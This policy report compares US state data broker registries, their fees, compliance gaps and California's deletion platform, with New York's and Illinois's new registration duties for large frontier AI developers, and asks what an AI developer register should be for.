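# What data broker registries teach about registering AI developers

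## Registration laws, data brokers and frontier AI developers

A registration law requires a business to give a public body information about itself, usually who it is, how to reach it and what it does, and often to pay a fee. The business doesn't need permission to operate, whereas a licensing law requires it to get approval first, which the licensing body can refuse. Doctors and banks need licences, but a company that sells lists of mobile phone numbers in Texas only has to register.

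Four US states (Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon) run registers of data brokers, which are businesses that sell personal information about people they have no direct relationship with. On 10 November 2026 New York opened a register for large developers of frontier AI models, and there are proposals to register AI developers more widely. New York's register is only a few weeks old, but Vermont's dates from 2019, long enough to see which companies register, which don't, and how the state responds to those that don't.

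### Registration and licensing

Texas does little more than register data brokers. A broker sends a statement and $300 to the Secretary of State, who issues a certificate that lasts a year. The Texas Secretary of State's *Frequently Asked Questions for Data Brokers* states that registration "does not imply approval or endorsement." The office has no power to investigate brokers or regulate how they do business; complaints go to the state's Attorney General. Oregon's requirements are only slightly stricter. According to the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Data Broker Registry*, the division verifies that an applicant has an active registration to do business in the state, but requires no fingerprinting, background check, training or financial statements. A licensing body would want most of these, because it has to judge whether the applicant is fit for the work.

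A law can combine registration with elements of licensing. O'Brien and Garber (2025), in *Data Broker Registry*, told a committee of the Oregon legislature that a broker must register before it collects, sells or licenses personal data, and that the state's rules set conditions for revoking a registration. The Oregon Division of Financial Regulation's *Data brokers must register* (2023) mentions that a broker that fails to comply could be barred from the state. Connecticut's wording goes a little further. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026) forbids unregistered brokers to sell personal data in the state from 1 January 2027, and refers to "applications" that a department "may approve" through a multistate licensing system. The section that creates the register sets no test of fitness, so it probably still counts as registration. But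 an official who can withhold a registration that a firm needs in order to trade has much of a licensor's power, whatever the statute's title. Drafters can check whether a bill lets the agency turn down a complete and truthful filing, in which case it creates a licence.

### What data brokers do

SalesIntel Research, a Virginia company, is an example of a data broker that few people outside the trade will know. It offers more than 200 million professional contacts and 54 million mobile phone numbers, along with inferences about people's career changes. One of its products identifies the accounts behind anonymous visits to a client's website. The California Privacy Protection Agency reported these details when it fined the company for failing to register on time (CalPrivacy, 2026).

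Other brokers handle more sensitive data. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) lists reproductive health, citizenship, sexual orientation, union membership, precise location, biometrics and Social Security numbers among the data in circulation, and includes federal and state governments, foreign actors and developers of generative AI among the recipients. In one of the advisory's hypothetical cases, a broker supplies a software kit that other companies build into their mobile apps. The kit collects users' locations, the broker matches them to shops within 500 feet, and the shops buy lists of the people who have been nearby. The app's users never chose to deal with the broker and have no obvious way to learn that it exists.

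*Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, by the consumer group Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, mentions discrimination, government surveillance, data breaches, phishing, harassment and stalking as risks of the data broker trade. A public register is a modest response to these risks, but people cannot object to a company they have never heard of, and the register at least tells them whom to write to.

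### The four state registers

Vermont passed the first data broker law in 2018, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Vermont Strengthens Data Broker Law* (2026). The Vermont General Assembly's *Annual registration* gives both the text in force until the end of 2026 and its replacement. Under the older text, a business must register with the Secretary of State by 31 January after any year in which it met the definition of a data broker. It gives its name and addresses, explains how people can opt out and which activities they cannot opt out of, and states whether it vets its buyers. It also reports how many security breaches it had in the past year and, if it knows that it holds data on minors, its practices for that data. The Secretary of State's office told Maass that anyone can download the full dataset (*Vermont Data Broker DB*).

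Vermont's replacement law requires much more of brokers. From 1 January 2027, they must state whether they collect any of ten kinds of data, from precise location to driver's licence numbers. They must also disclose whether in the past year they shared data with or sold it to foreign actors, governments, law enforcement (other than under a court order) or developers of generative AI. A new broker will have 30 days to register after it first meets the definition, and every broker will have to maintain a $20,000 bond against liabilities to the state. The statute now requires the Secretary of State to publish the filings as a downloadable spreadsheet.

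California passed its data broker law in 2019, according to LexBlog, and put its Attorney General in charge of the register. The Delete Act of 2023 moved the register to CalPrivacy from 1 January 2024. California's form already covered much of what is in Vermont's new one. Brokers declare which sensitive categories of data they collect and whether they sold data to governments, foreign actors, law enforcement or generative AI developers. They also report figures on the consumer requests they receive. The public register shows who the brokers are, certain kinds of data they collected and where the data went.

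Texas and Oregon passed data broker laws in 2023. The Texas fee took effect on 1 September of that year (Texas Comptroller, *Revenue Object 3175*, 2023). Texas's public search page shows each broker's name and contact details, the categories of data it handles, its breaches, and its statements on vetting buyers and on children's data. Oregon requires the least information. Brokers submit the names, addresses and telephone number that the Oregon Division of Financial Regulation (2024) prescribes by rule, and explain in under 600 characters how consumers can opt out. Oregon's register is also public.

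| State | Law passed | Who keeps the register | Annual fee | Source for the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 2018 | Secretary of State | $100; $900 from 2027 | Vermont General Assembly |
| California | 2019, amended 2023 | CalPrivacy (Attorney General until 2024) | $6,000; $9,500 for 2027 | See the next part of this section |
| Texas | 2023 | Secretary of State | $300 | Texas Secretary of State |
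| Oregon | 2023 | Division of Financial Regulation | $600 | O'Brien and Garber |

Two more states passed laws creating data broker registers in 2026, but neither register was running by December. Connecticut's governor signed its law on 27 May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, and brokers there will pay $2,500 a year to the Department of Consumer Protection. New Jersey's legislature introduced and passed its bill between 28 and 30 June, and the governor signed it immediately. Brandmeyer points out in *Data Brokers & Beyond* that the New Jersey law also covers "data collectors", businesses that know their customers and sell those customers' data to brokers. Fees under the law range from $5,000 to $1.5 million, depending on how many residents' data a company sells.

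New Jersey's haste has delayed enforcement of its law. WilmerHale's *New Jersey Enacts Law Establishing Data Broker Registration Regime* (2026) reports a senior official's statement that the administration would not enforce the law until the legislature fixed its defects. Greenwood (2026) reported in *'It Would Cost Us Millions'* that political data brokers were still waiting at the end of September to see whether lawmakers would do so. The state expects to hold its first registration period from April to June 2027, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Update on New Jersey's New Data Broker Rule* (2026). Including New Jersey, six states have passed laws creating a register, and four have one in operation. Stauss and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Independence Day surprise*, call New Jersey the seventh state, apparently because they count a data broker law that doesn't create a register.

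### From a list to a deletion system

In its first years California's register was little more than a list. Residents who wanted to be removed from brokers' databases had to read through it and write to each company. The Delete Act added the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, which sends a single request to every registered broker. Residents have been able to use it since 1 January 2026. Since 1 August brokers have had to visit the platform at least once every 45 days, collect the requests and delete the data they hold on the people concerned, apart from exempt information. In *Discussion and Possible Action to Amend Regulations, Sections 7600 and 7611*, a staff memo to CalPrivacy's board, Rosemblat (2026) counted over 345,000 active requests. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that by 7 August people had submitted 450,000 requests and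 30% of registered brokers had begun processing them. The other 70% were not necessarily in default, since brokers have up to 45 days between visits. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse noted that the tool "can only work if brokers register". Deletion requests made through DROP don't reach unregistered brokers, so gaps in the register matter more than they did before.

The deletion system explains why California's fees are far higher than those of the other three states. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, caps the fee at the reasonable costs of the register's website and the deletion mechanism. The agency's board raised the fee from $400 to $6,600 for 2025, according to Cooley's *CPPA Adopts Data Broker Registration Regulations* (2024). The fee fell to $6,000 for 2026, according to CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, and the board has since set it at $9,500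 for 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *CalPrivacy Authorizes Rulemaking on Opt-Out Signals, Raises Data Broker Fees* (2026).

Rosemblat put the cost of running the register and DROP at about $6 million for fiscal year 2026–27 and $5.5 million for the year after. Just over 580 brokers registered in 2026, and 580 payments of $9,500 would come to $5.5 million. Vermont, which has no deletion system to support, has charged $100. Keeping a list is evidently cheap, and the expense begins when a state uses the list for something more, such as handling deletion requests. In California, the brokers that register pay for this, including the share of those that should register but don't.

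### Frontier AI developers and training compute

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. The laws of California and New York use a more precise threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). During training, developers pass huge quantities of text, images and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers a little each time, and every adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations.

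An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and a cluster of 100,000 would take about a month. At $2 per chip per hour, the computing would cost around $140 million, not counting salaries, failed experiments or data.

Few companies can spend that much. The obvious American candidates are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so any count relies on outside estimates, but the worldwide total is more likely a dozen or two than a few hundred. Both states narrow the group further by defining a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies have to register under New York's RAISE Act, the frontier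 AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### How far the comparison goes

Registration laws for data brokers and frontier AI developers both rely on companies to identify themselves. The state publishes a definition, and each company decides whether it applies. The Texas Secretary of State says that the office cannot determine whether a particular broker has to register, and that the broker must work it out for itself. A broker that decides it falls outside the definition does not file, and usually tells no one. This private decision, called a self-exemption, may be correct, but an outsider cannot distinguish a company that rightly stays off the register from one that is breaking the law. An AI developer makes the same private decision when it adds up its own computing operations and its group's revenue, and the public cannot see either figure precisely unless the company discloses it.

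Data brokers far outnumber frontier AI developers, which weakens the comparison between them. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found 750 broker groups across the state registers in April 2025, and that total leaves out brokers that have never registered. Frontier AI developers are few and well known enough that an attentive newspaper reader could name most of them.

Brokers and frontier developers also have different motives. Registering costs a broker a fee and, in California, exposes it to deletion requests that reduce the data it can sell, so a small broker may gain by staying obscure. Frontier developers seek attention. They announce their models, sell access to them and use them to raise money. For these reasons, the rate at which brokers fail to register is a poor guide to what Google or Anthropic will do. It should be a better guide to companies at the edges of the definition, such as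 a developer that has only just crossed the compute threshold, or one that trains a large model for its own use and announces nothing.

Data brokers and frontier AI developers cause different kinds of harm, which affects how a register can help. A broker's data harms particular people, who can look the broker up and, in California, have their records deleted. The dangers that lawmakers associate with frontier AI include help in making biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control, and individuals can't opt out of these. The main user of an AI register is therefore likely to be the government, which already knows most of the developers' names and will want other information from the filing. If one broker in ten is missing from California's register, a resident's deletion request still reaches the other nine, but the same gap in New York's register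 of frontier developers may leave out the one whose model causes a disaster.

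## How many data brokers register, and what the registers achieve

Nobody knows how many data brokers operate in the United States, so the share that register is unknown. The nearest substitute is to compare state registers to find companies that appear on one but not another. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, made that comparison in April 2025.

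### Comparing the four registers

Between 4 and 8 April the two groups copied the registers of California, Texas, Oregon and Vermont, along with the old one that California's Attorney General kept from 2020 to 2023. One broker can file under several names (Altrata appeared in Oregon under seven), so the groups matched companies with an algorithm that compared business names, email domains and web domains, and then checked the names of the missing brokers by hand. After merging such entries they had a list of 750 brokers that had registered in at least one state at some time. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Analysis Report of Data Broker Registration Gaps* (2025), a letter to California's enforcers, describes the method, and the groups sent similar letters to the other three states.

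| State | Brokers on the register | Brokers missing | Share of the 750 | Share of brokers on the other current registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 459 | 291 | 61% | 89% |
| Texas | 226 | 524 | 30% | 45% |
| Oregon | 275 | 475 | 37% | 54% |
| Vermont | 441 (including expired) | 309 | 59% | – |

Many of the 750 companies had no duty to register in a given state in April 2025, so the shares of the 750 are not compliance rates. Vermont's list goes back to 2019 and includes expired registrations, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's letter to Vermont. A company that sold data in 2020 and has since closed or changed its business still counts among the 750. Of the 291 brokers missing from California's register, 254 appear only on California's old register, on Vermont's list, or on both.

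Other missing brokers were exempt because the state definitions differ. Vermont's law covers credit bureaus that the other three states leave out, which probably explains why the Credit Bureau of Council Bluffs registered in Vermont and not in California. A few gaps came from the data. EFF later noted that InfoPay, which the Vermont letter lists as missing, had registered there in January 2025. California's register had also grown to 522 by the time the groups published in June, so some of the 291 may have filed late. Late filing can still break the law, and in 2026 CalPrivacy fined SalesIntel Research, which is on the list of 291, for failing to register on time.

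A fairer test leaves out the historical lists and counts only brokers that were then on another state's current register. Readers can count the overlaps from the letters to California and Texas, which list every missing broker and the registers it did appear on. Texas's and Oregon's registers together held 323 brokers, and 286 of them (89%) were also on California's. By the same calculation, Texas's register held 45% of the brokers on the other two states' registers, and Oregon's held 54%. The calculation doesn't work for Vermont because its published list mixes current and expired registrations.

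California therefore had by far the most complete register of the three, although it was by far the most expensive to join. In all, 255 brokers registered in California but not in Texas, where the fee was far lower, while 22 registered in Texas but not in California. Differences between the two laws may account for some of the 255, but Texas's fee can hardly have kept these companies off its register. California had brought at least seven enforcement actions by June 2025, which may have led brokers to take its register more seriously.

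### Estimating the brokers that no register lists

Even the 89% leaves out companies that have registered nowhere. Statisticians can estimate the size of an unseen group like this one with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If 90% of a second catch carries the mark, the first catch was probably about 90% of all the fish in the lake.

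With registers, California's list serves as the first catch and Texas's as the second. Of the 226 brokers on Texas's register, 204 were also on California's, which is 90%. California's 459 brokers should then be about 90% of the total:

459 × 226 ÷ 204 ≈ 508

Using Oregon's register as the second sample gives almost the same estimate, 459 × 275 ÷ 247 ≈ 511. The three registers together held 496 different brokers, so these estimates imply that only 12 to 15 were missing from all three.

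That result is implausibly good, as pairing Texas with Oregon shows. The two registers shared 178 brokers, which gives 226 × 275 ÷ 178 ≈ 349 for the whole industry, when California's register alone held 459. The method assumes that a company on one register is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. But brokers that register in one state tend to register in others, probably because they have lawyers who keep track of the requirements. Among brokers on California's register, 81% of those also on Texas's had registered in Oregon, compared with 32% of those not on Texas's. This makes the overlaps larger than they would be by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

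A third list allows a partial correction. The brokers divide up as follows:

| | On California's register | Not on California's register |
|---|---|---|
| On both Texas's and Oregon's | 165 | 13 |
| On Texas's only | 39 | 9 |
| On Oregon's only | 82 | 15 |
| On neither | 173 | unknown |

In the California column, the odds ratio between registering in Texas and registering in Oregon is (165 × 173) ÷ (39 × 82), or about 8.9. A ratio of 1 would mean there was no link. If the link is equally strong among brokers that are not on California's register, then 13 times the unknown number, divided by 9 × 15, must also equal 8.9, so the unknown number is about 93. The total would then be 589 brokers, with 78% of them on California's register.

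This estimate is uncertain because it depends on three small groups of 9, 13 and 15 companies. A standard 95% interval runs from about 30 unseen brokers to about 270. Lawful absences also distort the estimate. Vror and Saleseer appeared only in Texas, and if they handle only Texans' data, they were not required to register in California. The formula still counts them as evidence of hidden brokers, which pushes the estimate up. The larger problem is that no version of the method can count companies that would never register anywhere. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse thinks these companies should remain a primary target for enforcement.

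No other state has a register of AI developers to compare with New York's. Even if one did, frontier developers are so few that an official would do better to go through the candidates by name.

### Registrations over time

California is the only one of the four states whose published counts can be compared between years, even roughly. Different people made the counts, and they did not all count the same thing.

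| Date | Count | What it covers | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 493 | Distinct brokers over all four years | The Attorney General keeps the register |
| 2024 | 543 | Entries, 50 of them duplicates | CalPrivacy takes over; fee $400 |
| April 2025 | 459 | Distinct brokers | Fee $6,600 |
| June 2025 | 522 | Registrations | Fee $6,600 |
| May 2026 | About 570 | Registered firms | Fee $6,000; DROP open to residents |
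| October 2026 | Over 650 | Registered brokers | Brokers must process DROP requests |

The 2024 figure comes from *Consumer Beware!* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Irvine study. The May 2026 figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026), and the October figure comes from CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026).

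The April 2025 comparison gives one figure for each of the other states: 226 brokers in Texas, 275 in Oregon, and 441 in Vermont, where the count covers every broker that had registered at any time since 2019. Vermont marks expired registrations but keeps them in its dataset, so someone could reconstruct yearly totals from it. Texas periodically removes expired registrations, so its dataset doesn't preserve past totals.

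Excluding duplicates, CalPrivacy's first register, for 2024, listed 493 brokers. That is as many as had registered with the Attorney General in four years combined. No single year under the Attorney General can have had more, so registration probably rose when CalPrivacy took over, though these figures can't show by how much.

The registration fee rose more than sixteenfold for 2025, to $6,600, and the number of entries fell about 4%, from 543 to 522. Some of the drop may be duplicate entries disappearing, since few companies would pay that much twice by mistake. The fee may have deterred more brokers than the drop shows, because enforcement may have led others to register, but there is no sign of a mass withdrawal.

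Registrations then grew by about 9% between June 2025 and May 2026, which is the fairest comparison because late brokers join the register throughout the year. By October the count had risen by at least another 14%. Meanwhile, CalPrivacy set up a team to pursue unregistered brokers in November 2025 and opened DROP to residents in January. The duty to delete began in August, with penalties of $200 per user per day, and the agency announced three settlements with unregistered brokers the same month, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

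The agency has also read the law broadly. In AdExchanger's *Pay Attention to the Delete Act*, the lawyer Daniel Goldberg points out that under the agency's interpretation, "selling" data can include using it for targeted advertising, so companies can be data brokers without thinking of themselves as such. Some of the growth may therefore come from companies that had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the law did not cover them.

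Nobody can separate these causes with the available figures, because enforcement, publicity, the broader reading and the deletion duty all arrived within about a year, and there are no yearly counts from another state for comparison. DROP on its own should, if anything, have discouraged registration, since unregistered brokers escape the deletion requests. Registrations rose anyway, which suggests but doesn't prove that brokers feared being caught more than they feared the requests. A state could learn more from its own register by saving a copy on the same date each year and not changing the fee, the definition and the enforcement policy all at once.

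The growth also suggests that the simple capture-recapture estimates are too low. If duplicates were as common in October 2026 as in 2024, California's register listed at least 590 different companies that month, some 80 more than the simple two-list method estimated for the whole industry. New businesses and the broader reading account for part of the difference.

### How registered brokers treat consumers

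One of the Irvine researchers, a California resident, asked every broker on the state's 2024 register for a copy of any data it held on them. The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, gives residents this right, and companies have 45 days to answer unless they give notice that they need longer. The researchers chose access requests over deletion requests because a broker can claim to have deleted data without showing that it ever had any.

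Van Kempen and colleagues managed to send requests to 454 brokers. Of these, 195 never answered, and only 51.5% answered in time. A further 29 companies could not be reached, for reasons such as dead websites, missing privacy policies and email addresses that bounced. One demanded a notarised document. If these count as failures too, about 45% of the distinct companies on the register failed to respond to a lawful request. Brokers with a web form answered 71.5% of the time, compared with 42.4% for those that only gave an email address. The researchers suspect that many email-only brokers publish an address to meet the minimum requirement and then ignore the emails.

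The requests took almost ten hours to send. Nearly every broker wanted a name and email address before it would search its records, and 45 asked for more sensitive proof, such as a Social Security number, an identity document or a selfie. Only 22 supplied any data. So the researcher gave personal details to hundreds of companies, most of which ignored the request or said they had nothing. One person made one request to each company, and someone with a longer record in brokers' files might have had different results. But these brokers had registered, and there is little reason to expect better from those that hadn't.

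A year later, *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined the 522 brokers on the 2025 register. Brokers must publish how many privacy requests of each kind they receive and how they deal with them. The researchers read every broker's privacy policy before the July 2025 deadline and again 45 days after it. They found that only 9% of brokers published everything the law requires, and just over half published the number of deletion requests. In a random sample of 250 brokers, 43% didn't give people a way to exercise all of their rights, and 64% made the process harder than necessary, for instance by asking for the same information on several forms. The researchers blame weak enforcement, unclear rules and a system that leaves each broker to decide how to comply. A consumer who gets no answer can complain to the agency but generally can't sue.

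Some brokers also made their opt-out pages hard to find. In 2025 reporters at two nonprofit newsrooms, The Markup and CalMatters, found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code that kept them out of Google's results (recounted in Jackson 2026, *California's Privacy Delete Button*). That is about one in fifteen of the brokers then on the register. The register did help here, because brokers have to give the state a link to the page where people can make requests. People could reach the hidden pages through the register, but only if they knew it existed.

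### What the filings revealed

Researchers, reporters and enforcers seem to have been the main users of the registers so far. The Irvine and Stanford-led teams needed California's list to work out what share of registered brokers ignore the law. The filings also contain facts that would be hard to find elsewhere. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32 brokers declared in 2026 that they sell data to developers of generative AI. That is about 6% of the register. The figure depends on brokers answering truthfully and is probably a minimum.

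Other figures in the filings are less useful. When brokers left the number of deletion requests blank in 2025, the agency's system filled in zeros, so Gueorguieva and colleagues could not tell a broker that had received no requests from one that had declined to answer. Bloomberg Government found that 145 brokers in the 2026 register reported no deletion requests and another 130 reported fewer than 100. If that register works the same way, some of the 145 did not answer, which makes the figure weaker evidence that hardly anyone knows these companies exist.

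At the other extreme, the location data company Cuebiq reported 26 million deletion requests in 2024, which it attributed partly to opt-out choices shown in advertising and partly to requests passed on by its business partners. The sum of figures like these is a poor measure of how many people have used their rights. A law that required AI developers to report numbers, such as counts of safety incidents, would have the same problem unless it defined what to count and developers could not leave answers blank.

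### Deletion through DROP

DROP removes most of the work that the Irvine researcher had to do. At the study's average of 79 seconds per request, writing to all 650 brokers on the register would take more than 14 hours. With DROP, a resident proves they live in California and enters a few details such as a name, email address and phone number. The platform converts these into scrambled codes. Each broker scrambles its own records the same way and looks for matching codes, so it learns about a person only if it already has them on file. The broker then reports each request as deleted, opted out, exempt, not found or pending.

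The number of people signed up for DROP has grown steadily, from about 300,000 by May 2026 to 550,000 by the start of October. Tobin (2026) reports in *The Fine Print* that CalPrivacy put the number at over 600,000 in late November. That is only about 1.5% of Californians, and reaching them took a good deal of advertising. The agency had a one-time allocation of $7.9 million for publicity, which paid for airport advertisements, brochures in laundromats and stalls at farmers' markets. The allocation is more than the register and DROP cost to run in a year, and works out at roughly $13 for each person who has signed up so far.

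CalPrivacy reported that by early October, 99% of users had had data deleted by at least one broker and 70% by at least 100. Its November figure was an average of more than 200 deletions per user. If each deletion was by a different broker, nearly a third of the brokers on the register had data on the average user and deleted it.

This is hard to reconcile with the Irvine study, in which only 22 of 454 brokers produced any data. Part of the difference must come from the contact details used. The researcher set up a new email address for the study, which brokers could not have had on file, while DROP users enter the addresses and phone numbers they really use. Brokers may also find it easier to say that they have nothing than to hand over a copy of the data they hold. Or some of the deletions may remove little data.

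Nobody outside the brokers can yet tell which explanation matters most. As Tobin points out, the totals rest on what brokers report to the platform, and CalPrivacy's November announcement did not explain how it counts a deletion. A broker that reported "deleted" but kept the record would look the same in the statistics as one that obeyed. In June The Markup asked readers to help it test whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026). Brokers do not have to undergo independent audits until 2028, and then every three years, and they must show CalPrivacy the results only if it asks for them.

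## Choosing what an AI developer register is for

Drafters of an AI developer register first have to decide what it is for. A missing company matters more once the state uses the list for something else, as California's data broker register shows. The purpose also determines which questions go on the form, who can read the answers and when companies have to file.

Existing laws and proposals suggest four purposes for a register: a contact list for government, public transparency, a trigger for further duties, and a condition of operating. A law can combine them, and New York's includes elements of all four.

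### What each purpose requires

A register that serves only as a contact list needs the name of someone at each company who can answer officials' questions, a backup, and an update when either person leaves. It doesn't have to be public. Illinois's register will be close to this in its first year. From 1 January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids large frontier developers from operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives identifying information, including points of contact, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duties to adopt a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

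A register meant for public transparency needs a longer form and more carefully defined terms, because outsiders have to be able to use the answers. The data broker filings showed that blank or loosely defined figures can make a public register misleading. Drafters also have to decide what to withhold. Publishing a developer's name does no harm, but its training methods could help competitors and its security details could help thieves. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) reports that the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act would have made developers enter details of their foundation models in a public database, and recommends keeping some commercial details confidential. The final act, adopted in 2024, is more cautious. Developers of the largest general-purpose models notify the European Commission, which publishes a list of the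 models.

A register can also show a regulator which companies should be meeting other duties, as California's does for deletion requests. For AI, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework. The developer must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, normally every three months. These duties apply to every company that meets the definition, whether or not it has registered. This is safer than applying them only to registered companies, which would let a company avoid them all by not filing. An official can then compare the register with the summaries received to find registered developers that haven't reported, but won't notice a developer that neither registers nor reports.

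If registration is a condition of operating, companies must file before they start, so they need a quick and predictable way to do it. The state needs a way to stop companies that haven't filed. Hadfield and colleagues would also forbid anyone to use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask a developer for proof of registration before buying. For that to work, customers need a public list of registered models, even if everything else in the filings is secret.

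### New York's section 1428

Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text follows California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in most respects, but section 1428 of the General Business Law adds a filing duty that SB 53 does not contain.

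From 1 January 2027, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the state's costs. The act exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research on AI, and the state-backed Empire AI consortium. Because the ban covers developing and operating as well as deploying, a company can't stay off the register just by keeping its model for internal use.

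The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its major owners
- the names and details of three contacts, in order of priority, the first of whom must receive inquiries from DIGIT or other government bodies

The ownership rules depend on whether the company is publicly traded. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, it must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5%, along with anyone who held such a stake in the past five years. If it is publicly traded, it lists only owners of 50% or more. A developer like Google will therefore list little more than its parent company, Alphabet. The section doesn't specify whether an "interest" means shares or votes, which matters at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes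 with a much smaller share of the stock.

Ownership lists could help officials spot a foreign investor, or one investor with stakes in several developers. They could also help officials apply the revenue test, which adds up the revenue of all companies under common control. But if a company wrongly leaves out an affiliate's revenue and concludes that it is too small to register, it won't file a list of owners for anyone to check.

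Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if any of the information changes materially or the frontier model changes hands. The list of required contents includes nothing that identifies the model, so a developer doesn't have to name its frontier models or state when it trained them or how much compute it used. DIGIT could add these requirements itself, without waiting for the legislature, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the section doesn't limit what the office can require. As a result, companies can't tell from the statute how much they will eventually have to disclose.

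Large frontier developers share the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, including indirect costs, rather than paying a fixed fee. The section requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether the department should divide the cost equally, by revenue or in some other way. Because so few companies pay, each one missing from the register can add a lot to the others' bills. If administering the act cost $6 million a year and 12 developers split it equally, each would pay $500,000. If two of them were missing from the register and the department didn't bill them, the other ten would each pay $600,000. In California, one missing broker out of 580 would add about $16 to each of the others' bills. New York's registered developers therefore have a reason, which data brokers mostly lack, to tell DIGIT about a rival that hasn't filed.

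DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The section neither requires DIGIT to publish who owns them nor makes that information confidential. Elsewhere, the RAISE Act exempts safety incident reports and internal risk assessments from New York's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request the ownership lists, and DIGIT would have to release them unless a general exemption applied.

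Although developers may not operate without a filing, section 1428 creates a registration system rather than a licensing one. It gives DIGIT no power to reject a complete and truthful statement, and it sets no test of a developer's competence or its models' safety. It also doesn't provide for shutting down an unregistered developer, which instead owes a daily fine and the unpaid assessments. The section that imposes the fine refers to a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. A court would probably read the term as a large frontier developer's model, but a company contesting a fine could dispute that reading.

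DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). News coverage up to early December names no company that has registered. The deadline is still weeks away and companies have little reason to file early, so this isn't evidence of resistance. The list that DIGIT publishes in January will be the first good evidence of whether developers are complying.

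### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It does not require them to register. State lawmakers had shifted from liability towards transparency after the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the approach as building the information that future AI policy will need.

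SB 53 already gives California much of what a register would. Large frontier developers publish their frameworks on their own websites and send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official could compile a list of developers from these documents in an afternoon. A register would add a single official list, a contact who has to answer, and the owner's name when a company is private. It would also set a date by which each company has to decide whether the law covers it. A company can decide that it is exempt with or without a register, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies preparing for the New York law to begin by assessing whether it applies to them.

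Illinois requires registration. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The filing section has almost the same wording as New York's, including the ban on developing, deploying or operating without a current statement. The differences are mostly administrative. Developers file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, pay a fee, and renew every year instead of every two years.

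Illinois can use its register as a contact list in 2027 and also to track audits from 2028, when large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year and send the state a redacted copy of the report. For newcomers, the audit duty begins 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer. From the filings, the agency can see which companies should send reports and roughly when to start counting the 90 days.

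Registration is a small part of the three states' laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, without mentioning registers.

### Registering models instead of companies

New York and Illinois register companies, while the main proposals for a national system would register models. Registering models gives the government far more information, but developers have far more to keep up to date.

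Hadfield and colleagues wanted every government to set up a registry for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security might run the registry. Its main purpose would be to show officials who was building what, since in 2023 they knew only what the companies chose to disclose.

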